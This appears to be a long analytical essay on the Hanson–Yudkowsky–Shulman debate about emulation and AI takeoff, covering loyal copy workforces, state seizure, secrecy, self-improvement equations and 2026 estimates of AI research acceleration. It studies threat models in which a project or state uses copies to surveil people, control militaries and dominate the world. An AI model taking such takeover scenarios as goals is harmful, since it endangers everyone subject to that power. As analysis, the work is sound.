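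A project might keep its secrets more reliably by employing copies of one person. If each of 1,000 different employees is 99.9% likely to keep a secret for a year, there is only a 37% chance that all of them do. If the project instead uses 1,000 copies of one person who is 95% likely to be loyal, and the copies all behave alike, the chance is 95%. But in the other 5% of cases, they all turn against the project together. Shulman suggested reducing that risk by testing some copies to destruction and regularly restoring the rest from saved versions.

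Hanson doubted that copies would stay united. He pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. A firm seeking profit would choose to scan people who would be sane as emulations and able to earn high wages, and such people are unlikely to be fanatically loyal. It would also take time to learn how to alter human nature.

Reusing saved versions of an emulation would address part of this objection. If an emulated engineer spends a year learning about the project, the firm could then make 1,000 copies, run each for a month and delete them. The firm would get about 83 years of work for one year of training, and no copy would have more than a month to diverge from the version that passed the tests. This would suit routine work better than research, where people build on what they remember.

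The copies might also object to the arrangement. Yudkowsky did not believe emulations with ordinary human drives would tolerate being owned and traded for even a week. Hanson had not assumed they would be slaves, and said he preferred free emulations that rent their computers. But free emulations could join a rival and take what they know with them, so a project that respected their freedom would find it harder to act as a cartel.

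Shulman (2010) developed the idea further in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, arguing that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might override human values, but they might also help solve problems that require worldwide cooperation.

Hanson himself later described ways copying would make large organisations easier to run. In a firm of 341 people where every manager has four subordinates, one emulation running 21 times faster could replace the top 21 managers, eliminating the need for meetings among them. He also thought that copies of a few hundred people might make up most of the population. But he was describing a competitive economy some time after the transition, and he did not rule out concentrations of power.

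### What governments would do

Shulman also thought it absurd to expect a government to leave such a project in private hands, because emulations would drive wages below what people need to live and upset the military balance. Emulations would also become the majority, so democracies would have to either give them the vote or exclude them. He thought an American or Chinese president who understood this would very likely nationalise the project. In his view, a government was less likely to let it continue uncontrolled than to let private citizens own nuclear missiles.

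In his scenario, the state scans only people it has selected for intelligence, expertise and loyalty. It gives the copies a large share of the country's computers. Some copies control military robots and watch the population, which makes rebellion hopeless. Others do research at high speed until the country can extend its control over the rest of the planet.

Hanson replied that nuclear weapons are useful only for war, whereas emulations are a cheaper way of getting work done, so firms and countries would adopt them for profit. He said that war is rare and getting rarer, and accused Shulman of assuming that everyone would expect a total war and therefore fight one. Shulman did not think peace was impossible, but he thought that countries that saw a winner-take-all technology coming would need either treaties backed by inspections or good reason to trust whoever was ahead.

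They also disagreed about how far self-interest would restrain the winner. According to Shulman's comments in Hanson and Yudkowsky, strong groups often leave weak ones alone because they can trade with them or tax them, and this reason disappears once human work is worth less than it costs to feed the worker. One answer, from Hanson's 2012 talk, is that societies could kill their retired people and take their property but don't, partly because this would threaten institutions that everyone else relies on. This offers some comfort to property owners in the country that builds the emulations, but less to other countries, because the winner relies less on their institutions.

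Nationalisation would not necessarily concentrate the gains in one country. If the United States and China each seized the most advanced project on their own territory, the gap between the two would stay about the same. But nationalisation would probably make secrets easier to keep, because a state can pay for computers out of taxes without selling anything, whereas a firm needs customers and investors.

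Shulman noted that organisations often keep technical secrets for at least a few months. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, but it kept its secrets more successfully from Nazi Germany. Hanson agreed that people can keep secrets. He had claimed only that human projects leak much more to each other than early humans did to chimpanzees. That is surely true, but it doesn't rule out a project keeping its method secret for a year.

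A firm might even be able to earn money without revealing that it had emulations. Shulman suggested that fast emulations could produce books, music and computer games, which an existing company could sell online without mentioning who had made them. Yudkowsky pointed out that many software companies sell services while keeping their code private. But the market for books and games is much smaller than the market for labour, so a firm that wanted Hanson's trillions would have to reveal its emulations.

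The two sides therefore rely on different answers to several questions:

| Question | Hanson's outcome | Shulman's outcome |
|---|---|---|
| What does the leader want? | Profit soon, so it starts selling | Control, or larger profits later, so it waits |
| Do the copies stay united? | They split into factions | Tests and saved versions keep them loyal for long enough |
| When do rivals learn the method? | Within about a year | After the leader has put its copies to use |
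| How many emulations can the leader run by then? | Too few to overpower everyone else | Millions |
| What do other countries do? | Build or buy their own emulations | Fail to stop the leader in time |

Shulman's outcome requires nearly every answer in his column to be right, while Hanson's can still happen if one or two of his are wrong. If Shulman's five answers were independent and each 60% likely to be right, the chance of all five being right would be about 8%. But they aren't independent, because a state that seizes the project is more likely than a firm to want control, choose loyal people for scanning and sell nothing. The probability of a takeover could therefore be well above 8%.

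Shulman also argued that the copies could widen the leader's advantage by designing better emulations, but Hanson disputed this. In either case, the leader's advantage depends heavily on how many copies it can run in its first year.

### Which part arrives last

The number of copies depends largely on whether computing, scanning or brain modelling is the last part to be ready.

Suppose computing power is the main constraint on brain emulation. James Miller, an economist and guest contributor to Hanson and Yudkowsky, imagined a group with $300 million to spend renting hardware worth $3 billion for 1,000 off-peak hours. Its emulation might need ten seconds for a thought that takes a person one. It would be useless as a worker but would prove that emulation was possible, and Miller expected some people to pay for that at a loss to get into the history books.

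On those numbers, an emulation running at human speed would need $30 billion of hardware. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) assumed that an emulation could compete with a person once it cost roughly $1 million. Computing would have to become 30,000 times cheaper to reach that point, which would take about 30 years if its price halves every two years. If better software cuts the hardware needed by a factor of 1,000, it would take about 10 years.

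During those years, everyone could see that emulations were coming. Miller thought that governments would spend trillions of dollars trying to be first, and that the United States and China might take risks that both would rather avoid. A gradual arrival could therefore still lead to a race. But the contestants, like the drone firms in the earlier example, would use up much of what they stood to gain by competing for it.

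If brain modelling is the last required technology to arrive, computers keep getting cheaper while neuroscientists are stuck. Suppose that by the time they succeed, $1 million of hardware can run 1,000 emulations. A project with $1 billion of hardware would have a million workers on its first day. Each would need $1,000 of hardware, and one that earned $100,000 a year would earn that back in about four days.

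The hardware would already be in use, but the project could outbid almost all of its users. This would raise the price of computers, so some of the gain would go to their owners. A leak would also do far more damage when each emulation needs $1,000 of hardware than when it needs the world's largest computer, because almost any rival could use a stolen model, rather than only a few.

Sandberg thought that if scanning came last, projects might use a few brains as templates for many emulations. That would favour Shulman's side of the argument about loyalty, because more of the workforce would be copies of the same person.

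The same reasoning applies to AI. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a common argument that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, because computers would soon match the brain's processing power cheaply and researchers would develop the software within another two decades. But according to *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg's summary of their talk, hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 without an equally radical improvement in AI, perhaps because progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that researchers have to do one after another. If so, 10,000 researchers probably can't do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten.

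The summary then compares two cases. If the software is easy to write, AI arrives early and runs on the largest computer its makers can afford. They need more hardware to run more copies, so the takeoff begins slowly. If the software is hard to write, AI arrives late, when hardware is cheap, and its makers can run many copies at once. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for an arrival that was both late and smooth, and he noted that emulations also pose a problem if ample hardware is already available when the software is finished.

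This seems too strong, because even software that is hard to write could improve in small steps. The first emulations might behave sensibly for ten minutes, later ones for a day, and later ones for a year. Rivals and governments would then have time to react, even though cheap computers were already available. The arrival would be sudden only if the software went from nearly useless to very useful in one step.

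### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg generated 100,000 possible futures from a mixture of historical data and his own guesses to see whether computing, scanning or neuroscience was likely to be ready last. Each future had a randomly chosen level of detail that an emulation needs, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a path for the price of computing. Scanning and neuroscience each became ready at a random date, and the emulation arrived once all three were ready.

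He used two sets of data on past computing performance, one from Koh and Magee and an older one from Nordhaus:

| Result | Koh and Magee's data | Nordhaus's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing arrives last | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% |
| Median arrival, if emulations ever arrive | 2064 | 2059 |
| Computers never become good enough | 20% | 51% |

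The choice of data changes which part is most likely to be ready last, so the simulation can't be used to determine whether emulation would arrive suddenly. Sandberg advised taking its predictions "with a great deal of salt". The results show more clearly how much the order affects the number of emulations $1 million would buy when emulation first became possible. When computing comes last, that number is always between one thousandth and one, because the project spends its whole budget on a single emulation. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, the most common results are below 1,000, but some simulated futures reach several billion.

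A leader that spends $1 billion on hardware could therefore run between one and 1,000 emulations if computing is the last part to be ready. If another part is last and $1 million buys 1,000 emulations, it could run a million. The first result fits Hanson's view that a leader can't do much with a one-year lead, and the second fits Shulman's view. The figure of several billion should carry less weight, because the most extreme cases come from futures in which the brain is unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough follows a long period of cheaper computing. Sandberg was unsure how plausible these cases are.

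Electricity might also limit the number of copies. In most of the futures, the first emulation uses much more power than a human brain, and in some it uses more than the world now generates. The limit matters most when emulations arrive early and computing is the last part to be ready. If a breakthrough in neuroscience comes late instead, computers would probably be far more efficient by then.

Whether computing or neuroscience is the last to be ready also affects how much warning people get. If it is computing, emulations of small animals would show that the method works years before anybody could afford to emulate a human. If it is neuroscience, the breakthrough could follow a long period in which outsiders thought the field was making no progress. Investors and governments would then have had little reason to prepare, so the first project would keep more of the gain.

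### Emulation research in 2026

Researchers are far from emulating a human brain. They have had a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* for about forty years. The best simulations of the worm reproduce basic movements, but they can't learn and don't copy any particular worm. In 2024 scientists completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, and early models reproduce some of its circuits. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

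At the speed of recent electron microscopes, scanning a mouse brain would take 20 machines about four years. A human brain is around 2,400 times larger, so scanning one would take nearly 200,000 years of microscope time, although newer optical methods may be much faster.

Modelling could be harder still. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a cell responds to signals over a few seconds, but they know much less about how its connections change over hours and days. The most detailed scans destroy the tissue, so researchers can't use them to watch the same connection change. An emulation that didn't reproduce these changes might behave plausibly for a few minutes, but it could not form lasting memories and would be of little use as an employee.

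The necessary computing hardware already exists, but it is expensive. If an emulation needed 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at $2 an hour each, it would cost $40,000 an hour to run, several hundred times what most engineers cost. But AI companies' heavy spending on chips is likely to make computing cheaper whether or not anyone works on emulations. Computing therefore seems less likely to be the last requirement met than it was in Sandberg's main simulation, so a sudden arrival seems more likely, unless emulations turn out to need much more detail than researchers now expect.

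Max Schons estimated the costs of brain emulation in an article accompanying the 2025 *State of Brain Emulation* report. On his optimistic estimate, the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and a human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He added that the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on brain emulation.

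Most people who have compared brain emulation with AI now expect AI that can do most mental work to arrive first. This was less obvious in 2008, when Sandberg and Bostrom could point out that emulation had a well-defined goal and seemed achievable by extending existing technology, while nobody could measure how far away AI was. Since then, investors have put vastly more money into AI. Advanced AI might speed up brain research, but preparing tissue and growing neurons for experiments would still take months. The first emulations would have to compete with AI workers that were probably much cheaper, so the emulation project could not expect to earn the trillions Hanson described.

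Shulman's points about copies and state seizure also apply to AI, since a trained model is a file that its owner can copy. The point about waiting hardware applies a little differently, because training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. If a company trains a model on 100,000 chips and each copy needs 16, it can run 6,250 copies on the same chips as soon as training ends. An AI developer can therefore have thousands of copies on the first day even if computing power was the last requirement to be met, a possibility that Sandberg's case of an early, gradual takeoff did not include.

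## When a project uses its advantage to improve itself

A company that can run thousands of copies of a skilled worker can rent them out or have them build a better version of themselves. Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that would do almost nothing but improve itself. UberTool has found a set of tools that help improve one another. For example, tool A helps engineers improve tool B, B helps with C, and C helps with A. The company may sell some minor patents, but it plans to keep its main improvements for its own toolmakers until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

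The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. Six years later, his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

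In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure partly to how slowly his team's tools helped it build better ones. A mouse makes a programmer a little faster, but the programmer still has to think of the next tool. An emulated engineer who halves the cost of running emulations doubles the number of engineers the project can run on the same budget.

### Shulman's equation

Ten days after the UberTool post, Shulman expressed the emulation case as an equation in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, on the blog Overcoming Bias:

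ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here s is the project's accumulated research in researcher-years, h is its computing hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. A project with 1,000 units that each run ten researchers adds 10,000 researcher-years every year. Research reduces the hardware each emulation needs, so e depends on s.

Shulman did not say what e(s) looks like. A simple choice is e = c × s^b, where c is a constant and b measures how much research pays off. If b is 1, doubling the accumulated research doubles efficiency. If b is 0.5, the project has to quadruple its research to double its efficiency. With s₀ for the research done before the start and t for time, the solutions are:

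b = 0.5: s = (√s₀ + hct/2)²

b = 1: s = s₀ × exp(hct)

b = 2: s = s₀ / (1 − hc × s₀ × t)

Suppose a project starts with 10,000 researcher-years behind it and enough hardware for 10,000 emulated researchers. This is how its workforce grows on the same hardware:

| b | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12,500 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 16,500 | 27,000 | 74,000 |
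| 2 | 40,000 | infinite | – |

With b at 0.5, accumulated research grows with the square of time. The project gains 5,000 researchers every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. With b at 1, the workforce doubles about every eight months. With b at 2, the equation gives an infinite workforce after exactly one year. Something would have to stop the growth before then, such as the minimum computing that a mind needs.

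### What ten times the hardware does

Shulman thought that steady doubling required a very specific e(s), and a different one for each amount of hardware. With much less hardware, self-improvement would "slow to a crawl", and with ten times more it would explode immediately.

In the equations above, hardware has a more modest effect. Since h multiplies the whole right-hand side, ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times as fast and changes nothing else. If b is 2, the explosion comes after five weeks instead of a year. If b is 1, the workforce doubles every 25 days. If b is 0.5, the project starts with 100,000 researchers and has 600,000 a year later, but growth slows to 83% in the second year. For any e(s), no amount of hardware turns slowing growth into an explosion, provided h stays constant over time.

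Shulman also argued that a project with little hardware might lose its gains to diminishing returns, while one with a lot of hardware would improve itself explosively. But a larger project also runs out of easy improvements sooner. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which higher research productivity can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying.

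Speed still matters if rivals work to their own timetable. If they need a year to copy the method, a project with ten times the hardware fits ten years of self-improvement into that year. Even if b is 0.5, the larger project ends the year with 36 times its original stock of research, compared with 2.25 times for the smaller project. The limits on parallel research described earlier might reduce those ten years of progress to about three.

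### Does the owner get cheaper researchers?

Hanson objected that selling a product for more than it costs to make brings its owner wealth, but wealth doesn't necessarily give anyone an advantage in finding new ways to get wealthier. The owner can invest in research, but so can anyone else with money.

Suppose an emulated engineer costs $50,000 a year to run and rents for $150,000. Yudkowsky argued that the owner gets its researchers "wholesale instead of retail", and that this advantage compounds. Hanson replied that the owner gives up the rent on every engineer it keeps for research. Its real cost is therefore $150,000, the same as a rival's. He added that if buying from yourself were a big advantage, firms would join large cooperatives to buy from each other at cost, but in practice conglomerates usually do better when broken up.

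Whether Hanson is right depends on what limits the number of engineers. If the owner has a fixed number of computers, each engineer it moves into research is one fewer to rent out, so the cost is close to $150,000. But the owner may instead be able to run as many engineers as it likes at $50,000 each, and keep the rent high by limiting how many it offers. It can then add an engineer to its own laboratory for $50,000 without taking one from customers. In that case Yudkowsky is right, and the owner does research at a third of the price others pay.

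Shulman expected hardware to be the scarce resource, which favours Hanson's way of counting. But he also made an argument that doesn't depend on cost. If the owner doesn't rent out its engineers, rivals have to hire people, who take years to train and can't work at a thousand times normal speed. The owner then gets far more research for each dollar than its rivals do, even after counting the rent it gives up.

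Miller accepted that the leader could earn more from each dollar but doubted that this gave it a financial advantage. If a rival needs a lot of time and $60 billion to develop an equally good design, and can expect to make more than that from it, investors will lend it the money. But if the leader has researchers that the rival can't hire, the rival may still take years to catch up, even if it borrows enough for computers and other staff.

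Borrowing could also help the leader, but Shulman saw two problems. Approaching lenders might alert a government that would then seize the project. A firm planning to improve itself in secret could also offer absurdly high interest, but it might become too powerful for any court to make it repay, so lenders would have to rely on its honour. He suggested that the firm could discreetly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who had computers to offer.

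### Selling now or improving in secret

Shulman argued that even an owner interested only in profit might wait before selling, because it would lose its monopoly soon after it started.

Suppose a firm could sell its AI workers for a profit of $100 billion a year. It could spend a year and $40 billion improving them, after which they would bring in $200 billion a year. Renting computers for this research costs the same as using the firm's own, so the research needn't interrupt sales. If the firm's intellectual property is insecure, rivals copy the workers within a year of the first sale and use them to make the same improvements. Competition then removes the profit. The table covers two years and ignores interest.

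| Property rights | What the firm does | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | Sells and improves at the same time | $60bn | $200bn | $260bn |
| Secure | Improves in secret, then sells | –$40bn | $200bn | $160bn |
| Insecure | Sells at once | $100bn | $0 | $100bn |
| Insecure | Improves in secret, then sells | –$40bn | $200bn | $160bn |

If the firm's rights are insecure, it earns $60 billion more by waiting than by selling at once, but if they are secure, waiting only loses it a year of sales. Weak patents can therefore give an owner a reason to keep an invention hidden, even though people usually expect them to spread inventions more quickly.

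The result can change if rivals might make the discovery independently during the year of secrecy. If that would wipe out the firm's profits, waiting is worth $200 billion times the chance that no rival makes the discovery, minus $40 billion. Selling at once is therefore better when the chance of independent discovery is above 30%. This threshold rises with faster self-improvement. If a year of research made the workers ten times as valuable, the firm would wait unless independent discovery was at least 86% likely.

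Yudkowsky thought a company that really believed in its self-improving tools wouldn't talk about discounted cash flows. But he also said that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity", so whether the company behaves like an ordinary business depends on how fast it can improve.

### Returns to AI research

Shulman's b has a close counterpart in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares the growth of research effort with that of *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, the return is 1, which is the border between slowing growth and explosion in Shulman's equation.

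Shulman assumed that emulations do all the research, so that doubling their efficiency doubles the research effort. AI developers also need people and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiplied the return to research by two other quantities:

strength of the loop = return to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points of capability gained from efficiency

As with the software and chip loops, the threshold is 1. Above it, progress keeps speeding up without more people or computing power. Capability is measured here with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so the last quantity is about 6.5 points per e-fold (roughly 2.7-fold) increase in efficiency. With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself if one more point of capability raises research effort by at least 1/6.5,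 or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold estimate was very likely too high, but they also thought the gain per point was rising.

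Their conclusion depends a lot on how quickly algorithms improve, and the estimates they collected differ. The next table repeats their calculation for each estimate, assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2025, large models | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
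| 2024 | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 2025, including later training | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 2026, including later training | 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. But if engineers were only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4%, which is too little on any of these estimates. Research effort may also be growing much faster than the calculation assumes, which would mean the return to research is lower. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

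Two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" in a note from METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A loop weaker than 1 can still speed up progress a lot. If its strength L stays constant and people and computers keep increasing at the same rate as before, capabilities eventually grow 1/(1 − L) times as fast as they would with no feedback. They would grow 2.3 times as fast if L were 0.56, five times as fast if it were 0.8, and ten times as fast if it were 0.9.

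### How computing power limits the loop

Erdil and Barnett pointed out that new algorithms need testing on computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research computing for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other training whose results never went directly into a product. They also cite an inconclusive attempt to measure how easily extra researchers can replace extra computing. They suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling the researchers would speed up progress by 10% and doubling both would speed it up by 100%, computing is the main constraint.

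Some improvements also work only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 then adds nothing until the developer gets more computers. If it doubles T to 200, capability rises to 40,000. In this case, even an AI that was brilliant at inventing algorithms would need more data centres to keep improving itself. That improvement would depend on chip makers and power companies, so more of the gain would go to them.

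Other improvements soon run out. If a program uses 50% of a chip's potential, optimizing the program can at most double its speed. A developer could therefore progress very fast for a year and then return to its earlier pace.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) identifies computing and data as possible constraints, but concludes from preliminary and sometimes mixed evidence that automating AI R&D could still radically accelerate AI progress.

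### Computers for customers or for research

An AI developer can use its computers to serve customers or to do research. By Hanson's reasoning, it should use a computer for research only if the results are worth more than customers would have paid. Developers publish little about how they make this choice. Cunningham and colleagues found no data even on how much of their research budgets developers spend on running models.

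OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a partial view. In October 2026 the median researcher's daily use of coding agents would have cost a customer $2,400, up 62% in a month. At the 90th percentile, it would have cost $23,000. Over a year of 250 working days, those amounts would come to $600,000 and $5.75 million. These are the true costs if OpenAI is turning customers away because it has too few chips. If the agents run on chips that would otherwise be idle, the cost is much lower, and OpenAI has the wholesale advantage that Yudkowsky described.

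OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If progress depended equally on staff and computing, and each could partly replace the other, losing 30% of its computing would slow a team by about 16%, which implies that the agents make it about 1.2 times as fast. If the team needed the two in fixed proportions, the computing answer would imply about 1.4 times and the staff answer about 1.7 times. People can misjudge such trades, but these figures are far below engineers' direct estimates of how much AI helps them.

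In the earlier example, the firm had to choose between selling its workers and keeping them secret. AI developers can partly do both by selling one model while using a better one themselves. By November 2026, Anthropic had three unreleased models, which had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Its staff were using its most capable internal model at work. The company could earn money from its older models while rivals had no access to its best one. That doesn't show it was withholding the newer models to get ahead, since its chief executive had called for the whole industry to slow down for safety reasons.

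### Measures of automated research

AI developers have started to publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI. OpenAI's figures come from *Research acceleration*, and Anthropic's come from reports described by The Indian Express and by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Developer | Measure | Earlier | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research tasks of 2–4 hours that agents complete alone | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
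| OpenAI | Research tasks of 4–8 hours that agents complete alone | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Anthropic | Research decisions where Claude did better than people | 50% (models from 2025) | 64% (April) |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 1 (2024 = 1) | 8 (second quarter) |
| Anthropic | Staff's estimate of how much AI multiplies their output | 4 times (spring) | 12 times (October) |

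OpenAI's averages don't show how much its agents' success varied by task. The agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run, but in only 35% of attempts to launch one and 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI says people remain central to its research.

Researchers have to interpret results and decide what to try as well as write code, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful because AI can easily write long programs. Some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

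A direct test gave a less impressive result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training method that worked as well as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the published method's improvement. The test covered only one method, but it suggests that agents which can do half of the shorter research tasks may be much further from doing a whole research project.

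### Has AI doubled the speed of progress?

Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), the company said in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. Earlier, in a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and coarse to show much.

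Anthropic then gave METR eleven weeks of access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, had as its main finding that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, the estimate was 1.9 times.

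METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the change, and tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If progress is twice as fast, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, slightly less than a doubling. At the ends of METR's range, that figure would be 1.2 or 2.6 times. The results therefore don't settle whether Anthropic was right in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

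There are good reasons to be cautious about the doubling. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later change look larger. The index also relies on tasks with clear answers, where AI may improve faster than at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a feedback loop could speed up progress in coding and mathematics without speeding it up in most of the economy.

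METR gave little weight to employees' estimate that AI made them 12 times as productive. The employees had answered quickly in informal polls, and faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount. If the estimate were right, it would also be hard to explain why the models were improving only twice as fast.

A doubling would not mean that progress had become self-sustaining. In the formula above, a loop strength of 0.45 eventually produces a 1.8-times speed-up. But the full effect takes time, so the loop may already be stronger than the current speed suggests. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and was not confident in this.

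Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and defended the redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and could help others go faster, which would increase the risks. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Anthropic is relying on secrecy to protect its research methods, as Shulman expected an emulation project to do.

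Secrecy can also slow down the developer that keeps the secrets, as it did for the AI company that kept its software from chip designers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that shared improvements can make a whole field self-amplifying when no single organisation is. Suppose two equally advanced developers each have a loop strength of 0.6 from their own improvements and can gain another 0.5 from each other's. If they share, the total is 1.1, and progress keeps accelerating. If they don't, each has only its own 0.6, and its progress levels off at 2.5 times the speed it would have with no feedback. A developer far ahead of its rivals has less to learn from them, so it loses less by keeping its methods secret.

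## How quickly rivals catch up

Anthropic's unpublished methods give it an advantage only until its rivals work them out or find others as good. The time this takes is Anthropic's *lead time*. A lead of a few months is common in software and rarely makes anyone powerful. Whether it would in AI depends on how fast the technology is advancing and whether rivals can copy new methods quickly enough to keep up.

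### What puts the best competitor far ahead

In 2008 Hanson imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and asked how much better the best product would be than the second best. His list, printed in Hanson and Yudkowsky, contains fifteen factors affecting this gap.

How quickly rivals catch up depends partly on how many design choices matter. Suppose two equally good teams come across useful ideas at random. If each finds about 400 small ones a year, luck will typically put one team about 26 days ahead of the other after a year. If each finds about four big ones, the typical gap is eight and a half months.

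The best firm's lead over the runner-up also tends to be smaller when there are more competitors. If firms' quality follows a bell curve, the better of two firms is on average 1.13 standard deviations ahead of the other. The best of ten is ahead of the runner-up by only 0.54, and the best of a hundred by 0.36, although it is much further above the average firm.

Past successes can also help pay for new ones, which Hanson called cumulative advantage. For example, an AI developer with the most customers can buy the most computers and use them to train its next model.

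Leaks help rivals catch up, especially when companies share technical standards. A rival may be able to run a stolen training program immediately if it uses the same chips and software as the leader. Shared suppliers also narrow the gap. If the leader buys its chips from a company that sells to everybody, its orders help pay for better chips that its rivals can buy too.

Yudkowsky agreed with the list and suggested adding how much competitors' designs differ, because competitors with very different designs will vary more in quality and find less to copy from each other. He also suggested "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Hanson wasn't sure he understood this, and didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than a team of people with good tools.

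Yudkowsky expected that competitors would share less if they thought they were racing for one enormous prize. AI companies have since shared less. OpenAI described the design of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, but in 2023 it kept even the size of GPT-4 secret, citing competition and safety.

Hanson thought winners' advantage over their rivals had shrunk in the long run. One form of life seems to have eliminated every other kind on Earth, while far more competitors survived the rise of farming and industry. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily.

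### Why Engelbart's team did not pull away

UberTool, the imaginary company that improves its own tools in secret, would have to make faster progress than everyone else. Hanson took Engelbart's failure as a sign of how hard that is for a small team.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools sped up only a small part of the work. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of writing effort spent struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would have been 2%.

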